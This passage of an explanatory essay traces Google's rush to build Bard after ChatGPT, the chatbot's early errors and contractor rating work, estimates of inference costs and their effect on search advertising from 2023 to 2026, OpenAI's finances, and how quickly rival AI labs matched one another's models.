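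Pichai later said on a New York Times podcast that he had asked teams to move with urgency but had never issued a code red. The disagreement is mostly about the label, since nobody at Google seems to have denied the reassignments. Grant and Metz attributed the code red to Google's management rather than to Pichai personally, so both statements can be true.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google and still control most of the shareholder votes, had stepped back from daily work in 2019. Google asked them for help, and they met executives to discuss its AI strategy, according to Tabahriti in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Brin reportedly even helped write code. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told Kahn that they had come back out of excitement rather than alarm.

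Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the new chatbot, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Quartz reports that she told Wired the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Google opened the chatbot to the public on 21 March 2023, around when the 100 days would have ended if they began shortly after the December meeting.

### Testing the new chatbot against ChatGPT

By late January, employees were trying out a test version called "Apprentice Bard". CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* describes a memo in which managers told the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over its other projects for the time being. Some staff were to stop going to unrelated meetings. Employees typed in questions and gave feedback on the answers, and several noticed the answers improving within weeks.

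Google also ran the same prompts through LaMDA and ChatGPT. One was a riddle about three women in a room, two of whom have just given birth, which asks how many people are present once the children's fathers come in. ChatGPT answered five. LaMDA answered seven, which is right (three women, two babies and two fathers). But someone had noted in the documents that ChatGPT did well enough in a coding interview for Google to hire it at level 3, the usual entry grade for its engineers. The note didn't cover how LaMDA would have done. These few examples, chosen by Google's own staff, can't show which system was better, but they suggest that LaMDA was competitive in conversation and that Google's staff were impressed by ChatGPT's programming.

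One tester asked Apprentice Bard whether Google, which had just cut 12,000 jobs, would make more layoffs. The chatbot answered that this was unlikely, partly because Google's share price had risen by 70% since January 2022. The price had actually fallen by about 40% over that year. Apprentice Bard made this error even though it could use recent information, which ChatGPT could not yet do.

### The announcement and the telescope error

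Pichai had told investors that new AI technology would reach the public "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). The following Monday, 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, he announced the chatbot, called Bard (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, with a public release planned for the coming weeks. Bard could draw on information from the web, and it ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA so that Google could serve more people with the same computing power.

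To show what Bard could do, Google used the example of explaining discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before the James Webb telescope launched. The same answer appeared in an advertisement on Twitter, and Reuters was the first to report the mistake, on 8 February.

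*A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reports that Alphabet's shares closed at $108 on 7 February and fell to around $99 the next day. The drop wiped about $100 billion off the company's value, and people have since blamed it on one wrong sentence. A Reuters report carried by RTÉ also blames an event Google held in Paris hours after the error came out. The event failed to impress because it gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing using OpenAI's technology the day before. Because all this happened within two days, it isn't possible to tell from the share price how much of the loss the error caused.

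The episode partly supported what Dean had told employees in December, since ChatGPT made mistakes like this every day and nobody treated them as a disaster for OpenAI. But the damage was short-lived. By the May conference, Alphabet was trading above $122, higher than before the error. Google could also have easily prevented the mistake, because it had chosen the example itself and a quick search would have caught the false claim.

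Testing of Bard then widened to about 80,000 people, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises Wired's reporting. Some staff did not think Bard was ready. In February one employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

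### Public access and the switch to PaLM 2

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, through a waiting list for people in the United States and the United Kingdom. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called it an early experiment. This time Google pointed out a mistake itself, showing readers an answer in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer to choose from, and Google limited the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep it on topic.

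Google then improved the chatbot quickly. In April it added help with more than 20 programming languages, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. At the May conference, less than two months after Bard's public release, Google replaced LaMDA, which it had spent years developing, with PaLM 2, a newer and more capable model. It also opened Bard to 180 countries and territories. Google published tests in which PaLM 2 beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at some reasoning, mathematics and translation tasks, but some independent evaluators could not reproduce the results. Google was still wary of its own product, and in June it reminded employees not to rely on code from Bard or any other chatbot without careful review.

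At its May conference, Google had also said it was developing a more powerful family of models called Gemini. It announced the first of them in December 2023. The chatbot kept the name Bard until February 2024.

### What a 100-day copy needed besides a model

When ChatGPT appeared, LaMDA was more than a year and a half old, and Google had already tuned it on human ratings. The 111 days therefore measure how long Google took to turn a working model into a public product. A company without such a model would have needed far longer, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly incumbents in general can copy a chatbot.

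Google first needed people to judge answers. OpenAI had a constant supply of real conversations from ChatGPT's users, but Google had no public chatbot and had to pay for a substitute. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes thousands of workers at outside firms, including Appen and Accenture, some paid as little as $14 an hour. Raters said they had started to receive AI tasks in January. Some compared two answers and marked which was more helpful. Accenture workers wrote example replies, which might be a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style or corrections to computer code, and tried to file as many as they could.

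The raters complained mainly about speed. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline, and Google asked workers without specialist knowledge to assess answers on subjects such as medicine doses and state laws. Under its guidelines, raters did not need to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. In one example, dating a Michael Jackson film to 1983 instead of 1988 counted as a minor error. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, warned Congress in a May letter that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In June Appen dismissed six of the workers. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the company had fired them for organising, and got their jobs back before the end of the month.

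Google replied that the contractors' employers were responsible for their pay and conditions, that some raters were judging tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that the ratings were only one of many ways it checked its models. The second point is partly fair, because a rater who is scoring style doesn't need to check a film's date. But a three-minute deadline makes raters more likely to miss a mistake in a fluent answer and rate the answer highly. OpenAI used cheap labour too, and Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned $2 an hour helping to make ChatGPT less toxic.

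A follower might also try to skip some of this work by training its model on the first mover's answers, which is called distillation. Kahn mentions reports that Google had done this with ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to the website ShareGPT. Google told Alba that none of Bard's training data came from ShareGPT or ChatGPT. Some of the raters were still suspicious, because one had received an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's models.

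That answer is weak evidence. The raters did not know where the answers came from, so Google may have been asking them to compare its chatbot with a rival's. Chatbot text was also spreading across the web by then, and a model could have picked up the phrase from ordinary training data. The public evidence neither proves nor refutes the claim. The claim matters to the wider question because, if a follower can learn from a rival's published answers, the first mover's lead in user conversations is a smaller advantage than it looks.

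Bard also needed enough computing capacity to serve all its users. Even OpenAI, the first mover, had to stop new sign-ups within a week of launching ChatGPT because it lacked capacity. Google had some of the world's most advanced data centres, but it still chose the smaller model, and the waiting list let it control how fast demand grew.

The company also had to work differently. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers on the project talked about "Bard speed". Legal review of a new feature could take a single day, and work that might once have taken a quarter took a week. This suggests that much of Google's earlier slowness came from its procedures, which managers could change once they had a reason to.

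Finally, Google kept Bard out of its search engine. Bard had its own web address and a button for checking its answers on Google, and Hsiao and Collins called it "complementary" to search. Jack Krawczyk, who ran the product, described it to Kahn as a creative collaborator for developing ideas rather than a tool for finding facts. Keeping the two separate let Google call Bard an experiment without applying that word to search, and people's searches still led to pages with advertisements. But Google also gave up its main advantage in distribution. Billions of people already used its search box, yet to use Bard they had to hear about it, go to a new site and sign up, as they would for a start-up's product.

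In May, Google began testing written answers inside search in a separate experiment called the Search Generative Experience. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, told Kahn that the company was still working out where to put advertisements.

Both theories' predictions were partly right. Google's short wait after ChatGPT's launch fits the economists' account, in which an incumbent holds a product back until a rival's entry removes the reason to wait. Christensen expected a half-hearted response, and although Google moved fast, it kept its new product away from the business it might harm.

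### The first result

Google would not reveal how many people used Bard. Similarweb estimated that Bard had about 50 million visits in April 2023 and 142.6 million in June. ChatGPT had 1.8 billion visits in June, so Bard had about 8% as many.

These numbers count visits rather than people, and someone who used both chatbots added to both totals. The comparison is also a little unfair to Bard, which was not available in the European Union or Brazil until July. But correcting for these problems could not plausibly close a gap of more than twelve to one. Google had copied the product in under four months but had not matched ChatGPT's popularity. Bard's traffic had nearly tripled in two months, though, so the gap was not necessarily permanent. In July, Google also invited thousands of frequent Bard users to an online forum where they could give the Bard team their opinions directly, according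 to Fortune (2023).

By then the early forecasts looked poor on both sides. Google's search engine had 88 billion visits a month, nearly 50 times as many as ChatGPT, and its share of the search market had risen slightly to 93.1%. That share only compares search engines, so it would not fall if people took their questions to a chatbot instead. In a May survey of 650 Americans by Bloomberg Intelligence, 60% of those aged 16 to 34 said they preferred asking ChatGPT to searching on Google. Investors were also undecided. In July Alphabet's shares were about 23% cheaper relative to its profits than those of Apple, Meta and Microsoft, although they had usually been more expensive.

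Altman later said that if Google had taken OpenAI seriously in 2023, "they would've just been able to smash us". Fast Company, which reports the remark, attributes Google's hesitation to the advertising revenue it would have lost by answering searches with AI. But Google had reassigned whole departments and recalled its founders, so Altman's remark makes more sense as a comment on where Google put the chatbot. In 2023 Google did not give everyone who used its search box a chatbot by default. Doing so would have put Bard in front of far more people than used ChatGPT, but Google would have had to pay for inference on a large share of 8.5 billion searches a day, with a model that still made up facts.

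## What a chatbot answer cost Google, from the 2023 estimates to 2026

Three days after Google announced Bard, Patel and Ahmad (2023) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* that answering every search with the model behind ChatGPT would cost Google $36 billion a year. They added that running ChatGPT for a week cost more than training it, so most of the expense of launching a chatbot came from answering people.

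### The February 2023 estimate

Patel and Ahmad first calculated Google's revenue per search. Their sources put Google's traffic at about 320,000 searches a second, or 10.1 trillion a year. Google's search business took in $162.45 billion in 2022, or 1.61 cents per search. To estimate the cost, they applied the 34.15% operating margin of Google Services, the larger division that includes search. That gave a cost of 1.06 cents and a profit of about 0.55 cents per search. The cost covers far more than computing, including staff, crawling the web and the roughly $20 billion that Google paid to be the default search engine on Apple's products.

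They then estimated the cost of a ChatGPT answer, assuming that 13 million people a day each received 15 answers, or 195 million answers a day. They calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters needed 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 chips to write that many. At $1 per chip per hour, the chips cost about $694,000 a day, or 0.36 cents per answer.

The $36 billion is 0.36 cents multiplied by 10.1 trillion searches. By the same method, search made a profit of $55.5 billion a year, so the answers would have used up nearly two thirds of it. Google would also have needed 4.1 million A100 chips, and the servers and networking would have cost more than $100 billion. Patel and Ahmad called this a thought experiment and said the scenario would never happen, because it assumed no improvement in software or hardware. People often repeated the $36 billion figure without mentioning that assumption.

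### Redoing the sum

The estimate depends heavily on answer length. Patel and Ahmad had assumed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is much longer than most people want from a search engine. Four days later, in *Peeling The Onion’s Layers* (2023), they counted the tokens in 84 answers from Microsoft's new Bing and found an average of about 350. Using that length cuts the estimated cost from $36 billion to $6.3 billion. They also assumed that a fifth of searches would need no written answer, since many people type a company's name just to reach its website, which lowers the cost to $5 billion. They then accounted for Google's own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which lowers it to $3 billion. This last step implies that Google could produce an answer for about 40% less than a company renting Nvidia's chips.

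The number of searches matters nearly as much, and Google had not published it. *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Business, gives Morgan Stanley's figure of 3.3 trillion searches in 2022, a third of what SemiAnalysis assumed. Google's search revenue is the same under either count, so a lower count means more revenue per search and fewer answers to pay for. The table applies both SemiAnalysis estimates to the two counts and to a round figure between them.

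| Searches per year | Revenue per search | Cost with long ChatGPT answers | Share of search profit | Cost after the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 trillion (SemiAnalysis) | 1.6 cents | $36 billion | 65% | $3 billion |
| 5 trillion | 3.2 cents | $18 billion | 32% | $1.5 billion |
| 3.3 trillion (Morgan Stanley) | 4.9 cents | $12 billion | 21% | $1 billion |

Other estimates from that month seem to conflict because they measure different things. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a search at about a fifth of a cent, which would make an exchange cost about 2 cents, well above SemiAnalysis's 0.36 cents per answer. But an exchange can contain several answers, and six at 0.36 cents come to just over 2 cents. Sam Altman had also put the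 cost of ChatGPT at a couple of cents or more per conversation.

The comparison with an ordinary search depends just as much on which estimate is used. A ChatGPT answer cost nearly twice as much as a search if a search cost a fifth of a cent, as Morgan Stanley estimated, but a third as much if a search cost 1.06 cents, SemiAnalysis's figure, which includes Google's overheads.

Morgan Stanley also projected that Google's expenses could rise by $6 billion by 2024 if a chatbot handled half of its searches with 50-word answers. That works out to 0.36 cents per answer, which is the same as SemiAnalysis's first figure only by coincidence. Fifty words is about 70 tokens, so Morgan Stanley must have assumed a computing cost per token about 30 times higher than SemiAnalysis did. Morgan Stanley's $6 billion and SemiAnalysis's $3 billion therefore don't independently confirm each other, although the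 Reuters report presents them as similar bills reached in different ways.

These corrections rule out the claim that chatbot answers would wipe out most of Google's profit from search, because it depends on both the highest count of searches and answers that nobody would want to read on a results page. The more modest claim, that Google faced an extra cost of one to several billion dollars a year, still holds. Alphabet could have paid that, since its net income in 2022 was nearly $60 billion.

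Google could not have paid for this immediately, though, because even the $3 billion version would have needed about $20 billion of hardware and data centres, assuming Google set everything up perfectly from the start.

### The advertising an answer displaces

An answer also costs Google money by taking the place of advertisements, as the pessimists of December 2022 had pointed out.

This second cost could be much larger than the first. SemiAnalysis's revised estimate of the computing cost, $3 billion, was under 2% of Google's search revenue in 2022. If written answers reduced that advertising revenue by 2%, Google would lose more than it spent on computing, and a 10% reduction would cost it $16 billion a year. These comparisons use totals, so they don't depend on the number of searches. Cheaper chips could therefore solve only part of Google's problem.

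Google's advertising revenue comes from a minority of searches. Google has said that, over four years, 80% of searches had no advertisements at the top of the results, and fewer than 5% had four top advertisements. A search for why the sky is blue earns Google little, while a search for car insurance might earn it several dollars. Google could in principle write answers only for searches of the first kind. Patel and Ahmad pointed out that revenue also varies by user. A suburban American woman brings in far more per advertisement than a farmer in India, so a search company has a commercial reason to give expensive answers only to the people advertisers value most.

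Both burdens were lighter for Google's competitors. OpenAI had no search advertising to lose, so a question that moved from Google to ChatGPT cost it only the computing. Microsoft had a search engine, but a small one, and told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. By SemiAnalysis's first, high estimate, answering 1% of Google's searches would have cost about $360 million. Microsoft also had to pay for answers to the searches it already handled, but the trade was still attractive. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that the new Bing would add to gross profit even though it cost more to run. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the gross margin of search would "drop forever", which threatened Google far more than Microsoft.

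This is the replacement effect, and the new product also cost more to run than the old one. Suppose that a search earned Google 1.61 cents and cost it 1.06 cents. If a written answer added 0.04 cents in computing costs and displaced a tenth of the advertising revenue, Google's profit on that search would fall from 0.55 to 0.35 cents. A competitor that won the same search from Google, with the same costs and the same reduced advertising revenue, would gain 0.35 cents.

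### Why Bard began with a small model

Google said it ran Bard on a small version of LaMDA so that it could serve more people. Patel and Ahmad argued that Google had no choice, because it could not afford to run PaLM, its larger and far more capable model, for everyone.

Speed was a problem as well as money. Patel and Ahmad noted that even a delay of a few hundred milliseconds affects how much people search. They calculated that if Google allowed PaLM two seconds, about four times as long as a normal search takes, the model could read only 60 tokens and write 20, enough for a short question and a one-sentence reply. This would have occupied 64 of Google's chips. When they compared the two companies' new products, Bard responded much faster than Bing but seemed considerably less capable.

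The cost argument is weaker for Bard than for search, because Google kept the two separate. At five answers per visit and SemiAnalysis's original 0.36 cents per answer, Bard's estimated 142.6 million visits in June 2023 would have cost about $2.5 million, which is trivial for Alphabet. In February, Google could not have known how few people would use Bard, and it needed to have chips ready for many more users. But once Google knew how many people were using it, the cost of computing cannot explain why Bard was worse than ChatGPT. Google's switch to PaLM 2 three months after announcing Bard also suggests that the small model was a precaution.

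Using a weaker chatbot to save money may have hurt Google. Patel and Ahmad warned at the time that it would give Google a worse product and less useful feedback, while OpenAI and Microsoft learned from people using a better chatbot. They thought Google was optimising costs before anyone knew how people would use chatbots.

Others in the industry did regard cost as a serious obstacle in early 2023. Paul Daugherty, the chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, said cost and accuracy were the two main reasons large search and social media companies had not rolled out chatbots overnight. Richard Socher, who ran the small search engine You.com, said that adding AI chat and related features had raised his company's expenses by 30% to 50%. Hennessy was less worried, calling the cost of inference "a couple year problem at worst".

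### How far the cost fell

Hennessy was probably right. In *Q4 earnings call*, on Alphabet's results for the last quarter of 2025, Pichai said that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over the year by changing its models, improving efficiency and using its machines more fully. The same money therefore paid for about four and a half times as much output at the end of 2025 as at the start. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said in July that responses in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, cost less than at any time since launch, even though they had become more sophisticated.

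Neither statement gives a price. Google did not say what a unit was. If it meant a token, the cost of a whole answer may have fallen by less, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they reply. If the cost per token fell by 78% while an answer used five times as many tokens, the answer would cost 10% more than before. The July statement is more useful because it refers to whole responses, but "lowest since launch" could mean a large fall or a small one.

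Some of the saving came from Google's chips, which it had been designing for a decade. Its newest chip for generating answers offers 80% better performance for the price than the previous generation, according to *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* (מנדזיצקי, 2026). If Google achieves that in practice, the same answer costs 44% less on the new chip. About 100 customers now use Google's chips, including Apple and Anthropic, a rival chatbot maker. In 2023 SemiAnalysis had treated the chips as a way for Google to limit its losses, and by 2026 they also brought in income.

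### Search advertising in 2026

Because answers had become cheaper, Google could show them to everyone who searched, which it had avoided in 2023. It turned its experiment with written answers into AI Overviews, summaries at the top of the results page. AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation. Google expanded AI Mode worldwide in October 2025, and it passed a billion monthly users within a year.

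Growth in Google's advertising revenue sped up for several quarters. Search revenue rose by 17% in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. It rose by 17% again in the second quarter. Any 2022 forecast that chatbots would soon destroy the business was wrong.

In the third quarter of 2026, Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier but almost unchanged from the previous quarter and below the $64.85 billion analysts had expected. On the results call, an analyst asked why searches were growing faster than revenue. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that one cause was "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode" (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*). This was a rare admission from Google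 that answers earn less than links, though it did not say how much less. Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% in after-hours trading.

Schindler ranked other causes higher than AI Mode, the largest being exchange rates. He also mentioned a change in European customs rules that hurt Asian retailers, who advertise heavily on Google, and the end of the football World Cup, which had lifted advertising in the previous quarter. His ranking gives a rough upper limit for AI Mode's effect. Growth slowed by five percentage points, which is worth about $2.8 billion for the quarter. If exchange rates cost Google more than AI Mode did, and the other causes also slowed growth, AI Mode accounts for less than half of that, or under $1.4 billion, which is about 2% of search revenue.

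Alphabet's quarterly filing, detailed in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), gives some reason to doubt the ranking. Paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the average price of a click rose by 4% in both periods. The slowdown therefore came from the number of clicks, whereas one would expect a change in exchange rates to affect mainly the price. Prices in local currencies may have risen enough to hide the effect, so the filing doesn't prove Schindler wrong. Slower growth in clicks despite many more searches would also be consistent with answers displacing advertisements.

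Google's defence is that most AI Mode queries are incremental, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them, as Schindler said according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Even if these extra searches earn little, they add revenue without taking any from the old business. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, which fits his claim. But the number of searches is an unreliable guide, because a conversation generates them easily. Someone who asks AI Mode three follow-up questions about running shoes adds three searches, but may also skip the page of advertisements where they would once have bought a pair. Google has not published a comparison of how much the same people spend with and without AI Mode, which would settle the question.

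Google is now trying to sell more advertisements inside the answers. It is extending advertising in AI Mode beyond the United States, and within the United States it is adding advertisements that appear over several turns of a conversation. Many AI Mode questions come early in a purchase, when people are still finding out what exists. Ehsan notes that such questions usually lead to fewer direct sales, so advertisers may pay less for them until Google can show that the advertisements work. Pichai described Google's approach as building the experience first, "followed by monetization" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

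Google's search business took in $162.45 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was running at more than $250 billion a year, over 50% higher. Google acknowledges that cannibalisation is real, but so far it has only slowed the growth of search revenue.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI had no older business to protect, or to fund its losses. Its revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and it lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which draws on audited accounts, reported a loss of about $38.5 billion for the same year. The figures are compatible because spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion gives the smaller loss, and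 the remaining $17.5 billion must come from items outside OpenAI's ordinary spending. The smaller figure is the better guide to the cost of running the company.

The gap widened in 2026. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its operating loss for that quarter, including pay in shares, was about $13.5 billion, so it spent roughly $2.35 for each dollar it took in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105 billion as planned (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

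Free users account for only part of OpenAI's costs. The company also pays to train new models, employ researchers and serve paying customers, and none of the published figures separates these costs. SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate of $694,000 a day, spread over 13 million daily users, comes to about $19.50 per person per year. A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would therefore have covered the computing for about 12 people at that level of use, including the subscriber. But most of OpenAI's other costs grow whether or not people subscribe.

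Advertising could in principle help pay for free users. Any company that sells ads beside a chatbot's answers has less room for them and often reaches people who aren't ready to buy, as Google has found in AI Mode. But OpenAI can accept low ad prices more easily than Google can, because an ad in ChatGPT doesn't replace a more valuable one on a page of links.

OpenAI has also committed to spending $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The figure comes from a small news site and may be far off, but even half of it would be more than nine times OpenAI's current annual revenue.

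### Who can serve free users for longer

Alphabet has much more money coming in than OpenAI. Its operating profit was $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 30% from a year earlier. OpenAI's expected cash burn for all of 2026 equals a little over three months of profit at that rate.

*Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on AI infrastructure, reached a record $51.4 billion in the quarter. Free cash flow, the money left after that spending, was negative $9.1 billion, and it had been negative in the previous quarter too. Over half of the latest shortfall came from a one-time expense, a $5.2 billion European fine that Google finally paid. But Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from the $175 billion to $185 billion it had planned in February,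 and significantly more in 2027. Patel and Ahmad had said that $100 billion of spending on servers would never happen, and Alphabet now spends that much on capital projects in six months.

Much of this money is unrelated to Google's chatbot. Google rents computing to other companies, and its cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion. These cloud customers help pay for the data centres that Gemini uses. Alphabet's purchase commitments of $924.4 billion are larger than OpenAI's reported $750 billion, but they equal less than two years of Alphabet's revenue, compared with nearly 19 years of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate.

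OpenAI has to cover the difference with outside funding. It is trying to raise $20 billion, which would cover less than half of this year's cash burn, and has given investors more time to decide. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. If investors stop funding it, OpenAI will have to charge more people or give free users less. Alphabet could respond to the same pressure by building fewer data centres, although its contracts limit how quickly it could cut back.

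On these figures, Google can afford to serve free users for considerably longer than OpenAI can. The main argument against this is that OpenAI's revenue is growing much faster. If it reaches $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI's losses will look far more manageable, and investors have so far been willing to pay for growth. But OpenAI made that forecast while trying to raise money, and it has just missed its cash-burn forecast by a wide margin.

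On 9 October 2026 Google began to limit people without a subscription to its lightest Gemini model, Flash-Lite, removing their access to the stronger Flash and Pro models. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists which models each plan includes, and Rijo notes that Google gave no reason for the change. Google does not publish the Gemini app's revenue or how many people pay for it, so outsiders can't tell whether free users had become too expensive.

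A shortage of chips may explain the cut better than a shortage of money. In July, Pichai had told investors that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more computing than it could provide. Google can't rent a chip to a cloud customer while using it to answer free users' questions, so as demand for computing grows, a free answer costs Google more in lost income even when it costs less to produce. OpenAI faces a similar choice about its chips, but it has more to lose by making ChatGPT worse because it has no search business to fall back on.

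## How long it took to match the models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one ChatGPT started with, on 14 March 2023, a week before Google opened Bard to the public. Google therefore had a rival chatbot, but its model had fallen further behind OpenAI's. Google took most of a year to match GPT-4, and the exact time depends on the test.

When companies launch a model, they publish its results on tests they chose themselves. Independent groups run the same tests on every model and combine the scores. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which puts models from 2023 onwards on one scale. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on it, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 154. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Intelligence Index, which it rebuilds as the tests become too easy for new models, and a Progress Index for comparisons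 over time. Each delay in the table below is the time from a model's release to the release of a rival that reached its score on the test named.

| Leader | Rival that matched it | Delay | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), 14 March 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google), announced 6 December 2023, public 8 February 2024 | 267 or 331 days | Google's own exam results |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 4 March 2024 | 356 days | Anthropic's own exam results |
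| GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), 14 May 2024 | 427 days | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token input, 15 February 2024 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), 14 April 2025 | 424 days | Length of text accepted |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Epoch AI |
| o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google), 21 January 2025 | 131 days | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 25 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI), 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Epoch AI |
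| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 103 days | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | 23 days | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 28 October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 9 November 2026 | 12 days | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 17 November 2026 | 20 days | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index |
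| Claude Fable 5.2 | None by 3 December 2026 | 24 days so far | Artificial Analysis, Progress Index |

Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but the two scores came from different methods. Google had Gemini work through each question 32 times and usually took the most common answer, while GPT-4 answered directly after seeing five examples. With the same five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 1.5 Pro is barely a point above GPT-4, well within the margin of error, and it came out a day after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with a better model, GPT-4o. Google therefore matched GPT-4 between nine and fourteen months after its release. Eleven months is a fair figure if a model counts only once people can use it.

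The delays of two or three weeks are poor measures of how quickly a company can copy a rival. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and it had published o3's results in December 2024, three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose three equally able companies each release a new best model every four months, on unrelated dates. The wait from one company's release to the next release by either of the others would average 40 days, even if nobody copied anything. The delays after GPT-4 and o1-preview are better measures of copying, because they are well above that figure and rivals had nothing comparable on sale. The fourteen months OpenAI took to match the million-token input are harder to interpret, because few of its customers may have wanted to submit inputs as long as several novels.

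### The lead in autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It was Google's first model above its cheaper Flash class in more than seven months. Google had last held first place in April, in a tie with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) by the Chinese business site 虎嗅.

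On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests. On the new version Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The two had tied within the previous four weeks, and the gap came from the change of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A day later Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon at 59, though only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and GPT-6.2 Astra also passed Carbon (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, came third the next day (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

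Each of the three companies led on some test that month. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ranking for 9 to 15 November put Carbon first with 1,526 points and Argon second with 1,522, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), although Arena only lists new models once they have enough votes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and law. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index and Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.44, so a customer might reasonably prefer Gemini even though it scored four points lower.

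### Google's reorganisation and the Gemini releases

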